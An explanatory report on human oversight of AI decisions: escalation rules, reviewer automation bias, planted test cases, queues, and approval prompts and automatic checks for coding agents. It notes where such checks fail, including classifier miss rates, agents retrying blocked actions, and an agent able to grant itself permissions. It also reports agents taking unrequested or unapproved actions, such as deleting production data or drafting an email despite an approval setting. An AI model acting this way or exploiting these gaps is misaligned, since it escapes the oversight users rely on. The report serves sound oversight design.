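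Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session each annotator usually got worse. The rule still gained 0.9 to 3.0 points without any feedback on recent answers, so a company might get much of the benefit from a threshold that depends on how long the reviewer has been working. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from their usual pattern. Large declines may also be uncommon in short sessions. Among the 2,571 annotators in CIFAR10-H, Mou and colleagues identified nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their work. In a test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the simulated drift to make differences between methods visible, so those gains don't predict what a hospital would see.

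Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled fatigue directly. Their simulated reviewers improve over the first few cases, then get worse as they review more. The system counts each reviewer's cases and learns by trial and error how to allocate a limited number of reviews over a session. It can save a fresh reviewer for a hard case, or let the model decide a hard case once the reviewer is tired. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the system was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best earlier method on four image datasets.

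When the simulated reviewer stayed accurate throughout, no method of dividing cases between the model and the reviewer beat the better of the two working alone. This is partly because the reviewer's chance of error in the simulation depended on workload but not on the image, so the system could not learn which images the reviewer was better at judging. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers do not recover within a session. One test used a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, but the reviewer's answers were still simulated.

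Queues change the cost of a review. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, assume that reviewers are always right and show that the best policy is to send a case when

*e* > (review cost + cost of the extra waiting) ÷ error cost

The extra waiting includes delays to later cases, so the confidence threshold falls as the queue grows.

Saketos and colleagues also consider a system that starts without knowing how accurate its model is and receives the correct answer only for cases it sends to a person. If the model happens to be right on the first few reviewed cases at some confidence level, the system may stop escalating such cases and never correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

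They tested it with language models that answered each question 20 times, with the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On medical questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers matched. Treating the score as calibrated on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. The experts in these tests never made mistakes, so the results do not show how the method would perform with fallible reviewers.

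*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for assigning cases when reviewers come and go and their skills change. The system gets feedback only on the option it chose for each case, so it sometimes has to choose at random to find out whether another would have been better. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule. In the main test, on 100,000 news stories in four topics, the system learned to choose among three generated reviewers as their specialities and availability changed.

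The random choices would be a serious drawback in many real systems. With the settings in that test, the system would choose at random on about 1,800 of the first 10,000 cases. Its options include the possible answers as well as the reviewers, so the marketplace would publish or block some listings at random. The marketplace could limit the random choices to reviewers, but the proof would no longer apply as it stands.

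### One reader or two in breast screening

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but has to catch enough of them to justify the extra cost. In the marketplace, a second $0.50 review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of error by at least 10 percentage points. A reduction that large is impossible when the first reviewer is wrong less than 10% of the time, and unlikely when both reviewers see the same photographs and make the same mistakes. In cancer screening, a missed case is so serious that many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

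The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the main field test of using AI to decide how many people review a case. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, the system's marks on suspicious areas.

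An earlier analysis, which Kristina Lång and colleagues published in 2023, found that this reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial's main results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening identifies, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

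The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, which the researchers defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher than in the control group. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval is below the 20% margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, because the interval also includes no difference and a moderate increase.

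The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening (338 against 262), while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help tell them apart.

The trial also cannot show how much of the result is due to triage, the step that assigns one or two radiologists. Unlike in the control group, most women in the AI-supported group had only one radiologist, and the radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks. The marks might have helped radiologists find more cancers, while the lack of a second reader might have caused them to miss some. To separate these effects, a trial would need more groups, such as one with triage but no visible scores or marks, and one where two radiologists read every examination with the AI's help.

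This makes the trial good evidence for the whole package in a similar screening programme, but weaker evidence for triage elsewhere. A marketplace that copied the triage without marking suspicious parts of a photograph could get a different result. MASAI also did not test letting a model decide alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

### When a learned rule is worth its data

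MASAI used a fixed threshold on a risk score and did not predict which radiologist would do better on which examination. A fixed threshold is probably enough when reviewers have similar skills and are about equally accurate on all the cases they receive. It is also safer when the company has few cases with both a reviewer's answer and a reliable correct answer, because a rule learned from so few cases could favor reviewers who were right by chance.

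If reviewers have clear specialities, a table of their accuracy by type of case is a sensible next step. Reliably telling 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 200 checked answers from each reviewer on each type of case. For ten reviewers and five types of listing, that is 10,000 answers, or $5,000 in review time, plus the cost of establishing the right answers. In the earlier example with fallible reviewers, reviewers' mistakes cost $350 a day under the cheapest policy. If better routing halved that, it would pay for the review time in about a month. If the reviewers turned out to be equally good at everything, the company would recover none of the money.

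A fully learned rule makes sense when reviewers' accuracy also varies within each type of case, in ways that the system can detect from the case itself. It needs thousands of answers per reviewer and a fairly stable team, so it suits large operations where mistakes are expensive. Before adopting one, a company should compare it with a threshold and with the simple table on new cases, allowing each the same number of reviews. Otherwise, a rule could look better only because it uses more reviews.

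## Running the review queue so that reviewers catch errors

The earlier calculations treated a reviewer's accuracy as a fixed number, but it depends on how the company runs the review queue.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. People follow incorrect advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

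*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
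|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they trust, not how often a working product misleads them. The gap also includes the benefit of correct suggestions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separated the two effects by having people interpret X-rays before and after they saw an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

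*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it used experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas five of the other nine used paid online participants with little stake in the result.

People also accept work that merely looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed 43 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to find the reviews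 that need a second look.

### Missing rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment with artificial baggage scans, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

This could happen because people see less well or because they demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers, sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*):

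*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 84% of prohibited listings and wrongly blocks 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to block and the criterion rises to 1, they catch only 50% and wrongly block 2.3%. They can still tell the two kinds of listing apart as well as before, but they miss about three times as many prohibited ones.

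*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion, Hedges' *g* = 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The shift in criterion tended to be larger in small studies, so the true average may be lower.

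A higher criterion can be better when both errors are equally expensive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 listings are prohibited and each error costs $5, as in the marketplace. In the example above, the reluctant reviewer makes about 70 errors and the other reviewer makes about 159, because there are 900 harmless listings to block by accident. The higher criterion does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with cancers and weapons.

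Adding reviewers may not fix the problem, because they all become reluctant to flag rare cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each reviewer is more likely to miss a case than catch it, adding votes makes the majority more likely to miss it.

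Escalation helps here because it concentrates errors. The marketplace's classifier is wrong on 27% of escalated listings but only 0.3% of the safest ones. Reviewers checking a random sample of the safe listings are much more likely to miss errors than those working on the escalated ones. The company could reduce this risk by mixing the sample into the escalation queue without marking it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns of the reverse effect in hospitals, where sorting scans by risk may shift a radiologist's decision point without their noticing.

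### Tired, distracted and rushed reviewers

Misses may also come from drifting attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, breaks should help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious. How quickly attention fades probably depends on the person and the length of the session. Large declines were rare in the earlier study of reviewer drift, so a company should look at its own records before setting a schedule for everyone.

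Time pressure seems to make people rely on the model a little more. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average reliance was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad and slightly lowered their accuracy. Other results conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the effect may depend on the task.

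Fining people for mistakes may not help. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision but only 10% longer considering the AI's advice. They used that advice less appropriately than those without that pressure.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who depends on a model may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points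 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nineteen doctors took part, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. It also did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani points out in expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so heavier workload may explain part of the result.

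A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
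| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors might rely on the tool while they have it and recover once it is gone. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

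### What reviewers see and do

The best-supported design choice is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also gives the company a record of each reviewer's initial judgement. The company needs that record to use a measure of automation bias described in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which is how often wrong advice leads reviewers to change a correct initial judgement.

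The record also shows whether revealing the classifier's answer is worthwhile. Suppose reviewers first decide the 700 listings in the marketplace's riskiest band without seeing the classifier's answers, and are right 90% of the time both where the classifier is right and where it is wrong. They would be right on about 220 of the 245 listings that the classifier gets wrong, and wrong on about 45 of the 455 that it gets right. If they then saw its answers and switched to them on 10% of the 220 and half of the 45, they would add 22 mistakes and correct 23, so the company would pay for the extra review time and gain almost nothing.

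Whether to show reviewers the confidence score is less clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing overseers the system's confidence and limits when they make a decision. But a score can reassure people without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before seeing an AI's output. When they then changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The marketplace could use the score to order the queue but hide the score from reviewers until they have decided.

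According to *Trusting the Tool*, a model's explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. For a reviewer deciding whether a bag is genuine, a close-up of its stitching beside a photograph of a genuine bag is therefore more useful than the explanation "The stitching looks irregular". A receipt from the seller is better still, because it does not come from the model.

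Asking reviewers for a reason can backfire if only one answer requires it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. If agreeing with the classifier takes one click but overruling it requires filling in a form, reviewers will probably overrule it less often. The marketplace should ask for a reason in the same short format for both answers, such as a choice from a list.

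Reviewers also need enough time. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so it does not prove that a longer minimum review time would help. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62%, against 43% when they missed it). A manager who judges reviewers by clicks or keystrokes could therefore penalise the careful ones.

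Finally, reviewers must be able to overrule the model without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". If agreeing takes 20 seconds and overruling takes four minutes, an hourly target in effect penalizes overruling.

### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a case with a known answer that a company adds to the queue to check the reviewer's accuracy. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system tells them it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

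Planted cases can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped people find more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted cases, so planting fake handbags in a review queue would do little to help reviewers detect fake medicines.

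This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues, who found that feedback after every case makes people miss rare targets more often. The likely explanation is that feedback on every case mostly confirms that there was no target, so people come to expect few, whereas feedback on planted targets makes targets seem common. Becker and colleagues' last experiment supports this, because the benefit came from the change in apparent frequency and not from the feedback alone.

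Epping and colleagues tested the same idea with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the blood cell images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous too, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When 50% of the known-answer images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

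They also asked some people for a probability instead of yes or no, and used the known answers to correct the results:

ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = *α* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + *β*

Here *p* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected one, and the company chooses *α* and *β* to fit the known answers. If *α* and *β* are both 1, a probability of 0.35 becomes 0.59, which turns a "no" into a "yes". When 20% of the known answers were positive, the average of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. Probabilities corrected for each person and again for the group missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Correcting each person's answers but not the group's increased the number of misses. The method is useful mainly where several people judge the same case.

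In the marketplace, 24 planted listings a day would replace 24 real reviews. If those came from the 15% band, the classifier would make 3.6 more mistakes, costing about $18 a day. After 30 days, the company could estimate a 90% catch rate to within about two percentage points for the whole team, but only to within seven points for each of ten reviewers, which is precise enough to notice a serious problem but not to rank reviewers.

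If reviewers normally see the classifier's answer, the company can show a wrong answer with half of the planted cases and no answer with the rest. If reviewers caught 90% without an answer and 75% with a wrong one, automation bias would account for the 15-point difference. Planted cases cannot measure how often reviewers catch a kind of fake that nobody at the company knows about. They may also improve detection less than a second reviewer would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan.

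### How long cases wait

The marketplace's 1,200 reviews a day come to 150 an hour over an eight-hour day. For a simple queue, the average time from a listing's arrival to its decision is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

At 120 arrivals an hour, this is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. At 145, it is 1/5 of an hour, or 12 minutes. When arrivals rise by about a fifth, the average becomes six times as long.

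| Arrivals an hour | Average time | Time that one listing in 20 exceeds | Average with ten reviewers who take 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 min | 6 min | 4.8 min |
| 135 | 4 min | 12 min | 6.7 min |
| 145 | 12 min | 36 min | 14.6 min |

The formula assumes that listings arrive independently at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also treats the team as a single reviewer who takes 24 seconds on average. Ten people who take four minutes each have the same capacity, but each listing still takes four minutes on average to review, which is why the last column is higher. Real waits are often even longer because arrivals bunch, for instance when one seller uploads 200 handbags at once.

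If listings arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them, the average wait grows without limit, as it would under the earlier policy of escalating 1,200 listings a day. Cutting escalations to 120 an hour leaves the classifier to decide 240 more listings a day from the 15% band, which costs about $60 a day if reviewers make no mistakes. With reviewers who are wrong on 10% of cases, the cheapest policy was to escalate only 700 listings a day, or about 88 an hour. Ten reviewers could then spend five minutes on each listing instead of four and still have spare capacity.

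A company should decide in advance what happens when the queue overflows. If 180 listings an hour arrive for two hours and the team can review 150 an hour, the backlog reaches 60, and a listing that joins the end waits 24 minutes. Once arrivals fall back to 120 an hour, the team needs another two hours to clear the backlog. Until then, reviewers should start with the listings where a review saves the most, and the system should stop escalating those where it saves the least. Listings that could do serious harm, such as prescription drugs, should stay unpublished until someone has looked at them. Reviewers who are told to speed up will miss more errors, and the shorter queue will hide the overload.

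### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that these problems get worse when people supervise AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them, so its user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so loses the practice and the grasp of the situation needed to step in. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

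They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Examples | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Decide before seeing the agent's recommendation; answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Good for deciding first; little for the questions |
| Decision design | Ask for approval less often; group related actions; let software check what needs no judgement | Plausible, but people may trust the software's checks too much |
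| Monitoring | Track review times and disagreements; plant known errors | Good as a measurement; weaker as a cure |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in spotting typical errors | Uncertain, because the colonoscopy studies disagree |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Indirect, from the research on mind wandering |
| Role design | Expert overseers who do not profit from approval and have no output targets | Indirect, from the research on time pressure |

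Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing well. For example, a reviewer judged on review time can leave the window open. Testing reviewers with planted errors is harder to game, provided they cannot recognise the errors.

The evidence that people miss errors when checking an agent's work is much stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents wears down their skills. Dissanayake and colleagues found that reviewers missed a lot, but the experiment lasted a single session, so those misses don't show a loss of skill from overseeing agents. The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing for lasting damage, but their results conflict. The doctors in those studies also still did the whole examination themselves, while someone who supervises an agent may do none of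 the task and so could lose more skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. Dissanayake and colleagues' results offer some support for the objection. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional obvious failure won't keep people alert for long. Most users of agents never get a list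 of the errors they missed, so they have less chance to adapt than the participants did.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They argue that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that extended use of AI wears that judgement down. Research on explanations supports only a narrower version of this argument, because explanations do help when they make checking easy.

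The marketplace can manage the risk of skill loss fairly easily by having reviewers decide each listing before they see the classifier's answer, so that every review is also practice without AI. This doesn't work for an agent that writes a whole program, because the reviewer would have to write the program first. In that case the practice has to be separate work, and the company has to pay for it before it knows whether the skill would have faded.

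## Asking people to approve an agent's actions

With an approval prompt, an agent's proposed action, such as running a command or sending an email, takes effect only if a person allows it. Escalation depends on the model's uncertainty about its answer, but an approval prompt usually depends on the kind of action. For example, an agent may need approval to delete a database however certain it is, but not to read a file, even if it is unsure which file to read. Approval prompts can therefore stop some of the confident mistakes that a confidence threshold lets through. They also interrupt people for many harmless actions, which makes the rare dangerous one easy to miss.

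### A test with planted dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

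The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to allow a command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the check alone.

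Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed about the same. Fatigue probably explains the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many users avoid prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

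The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and experience.

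Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept seeing fewer approval prompts. The finding that people miss most planted commands is more reliable than the exact figure for how much better the check did.

### Evidence from other researchers

People did better in an independent experiment but were still unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

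| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The model in the second group prompted for approval of all seven unrequested actions, so a person approved each one that ran. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful, though 18 short prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

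People in the third group could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Their 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to notice a problem. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other two groups is less reliable.

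*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully do not take the same care with its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings about risk would change this.

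Approval prompts sometimes don't give people enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

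### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

One remedy is to save prompts for actions that people can't easily reverse. Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed this for smartphone apps in *How to Ask For Permission* (2012). Their procedure grants a permission automatically if the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would be merely annoying. Where possible, it builds other permissions into the task, as when a user picks which photos an app may read. When they applied it to 83 smartphone permissions, only 16% needed a prompt during use. They did not test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

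Practitioners seem to judge agents' requests in much the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 98% of 107 respondents said they were more likely to allow read-only access than other requests. In the same survey, 62% said they would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

A phone has a fixed list of permissions, but an agent can write a new command at any moment. The same command can also be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Claude Code therefore uses fixed rules for the simple cases and a classifier for the rest. In the marketplace, an agent that tidies up old listings could follow the same design:

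| Kind of action | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Runs at once | Search for expired listings |
| Easy to undo | Runs at once | Edit a page whose earlier versions the system keeps |
| On a short forbidden list | Does not run | Send customer records to an outside address |
| Anything else | Runs if the automatic check allows it | Run a script that changes 500 listings |
| Blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session | Goes to a person | Keep trying to delete sellers' photos |

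The company should apply the forbidden list first, so that neither the classifier nor a single click from a tired user can overrule it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes rules of this kind that hold even when the user has turned off approval prompts.

An action can be easy to undo and still be unsafe. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, lets agents edit files freely in the user's project folders but always asks for approval before they write elsewhere in the home directory. It asks because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and give itself more permissions. The user can reverse that edit in seconds, but not what the agent did with the extra permissions in the meantime.

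### How well the automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. A fast first step decides whether to block the action and errs towards blocking. If it would block, a second step reasons through the same information before making the final decision. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised:

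| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both steps could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because the sample included only actions an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

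After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 mistaken blocks. Repeated blocks are therefore more likely to mean that the agent keeps trying something the user didn't authorise, or that the classifier keeps wrongly flagging a legitimate task, and a person can tell which.

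Asking a person as the last step can also let through actions that the check stopped. In Yan's experiment, the model stopped all seven unrequested actions to ask for approval, and people then approved 46% of them. The agent should therefore try a safer route before asking a person, and the prompt should explain why the check stopped the action.

OpenAI uses a similar design in its coding agent Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex then found another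 way in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three.

The system clearly reduces interruptions, but the sample doesn't show how many of the 713 were harmful. In a separate test on invented cases of overreach, the reviewing agent refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security.

Users should also know whether a person or a model is deciding. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they often made people choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval".

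Anthropic's engineering report advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on "high-stakes infrastructure", and its August article repeats the advice for production systems. This advice is compatible with the experiment in which people caught so little, because those testers were clicking through routine prompts, whereas an engineer changing a live payment system can set aside time for one decision. The engineer may still miss something, so the company should keep the automatic check as well.

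### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also present its plan before it starts work, which can help people catch the mistakes that developers most often report correcting. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned risky commands. A person can spot a misunderstanding more easily in a one-page plan than in a long series of commands.

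The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but many rejections may be about taste or cost. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands only in prompts for single actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice one inside a plan. Approving a plan should therefore not count as permission for everything the agent does afterwards. If the marketplace approves a plan to "remove expired listings", the agent should still stop before permanently deleting sellers' photos.

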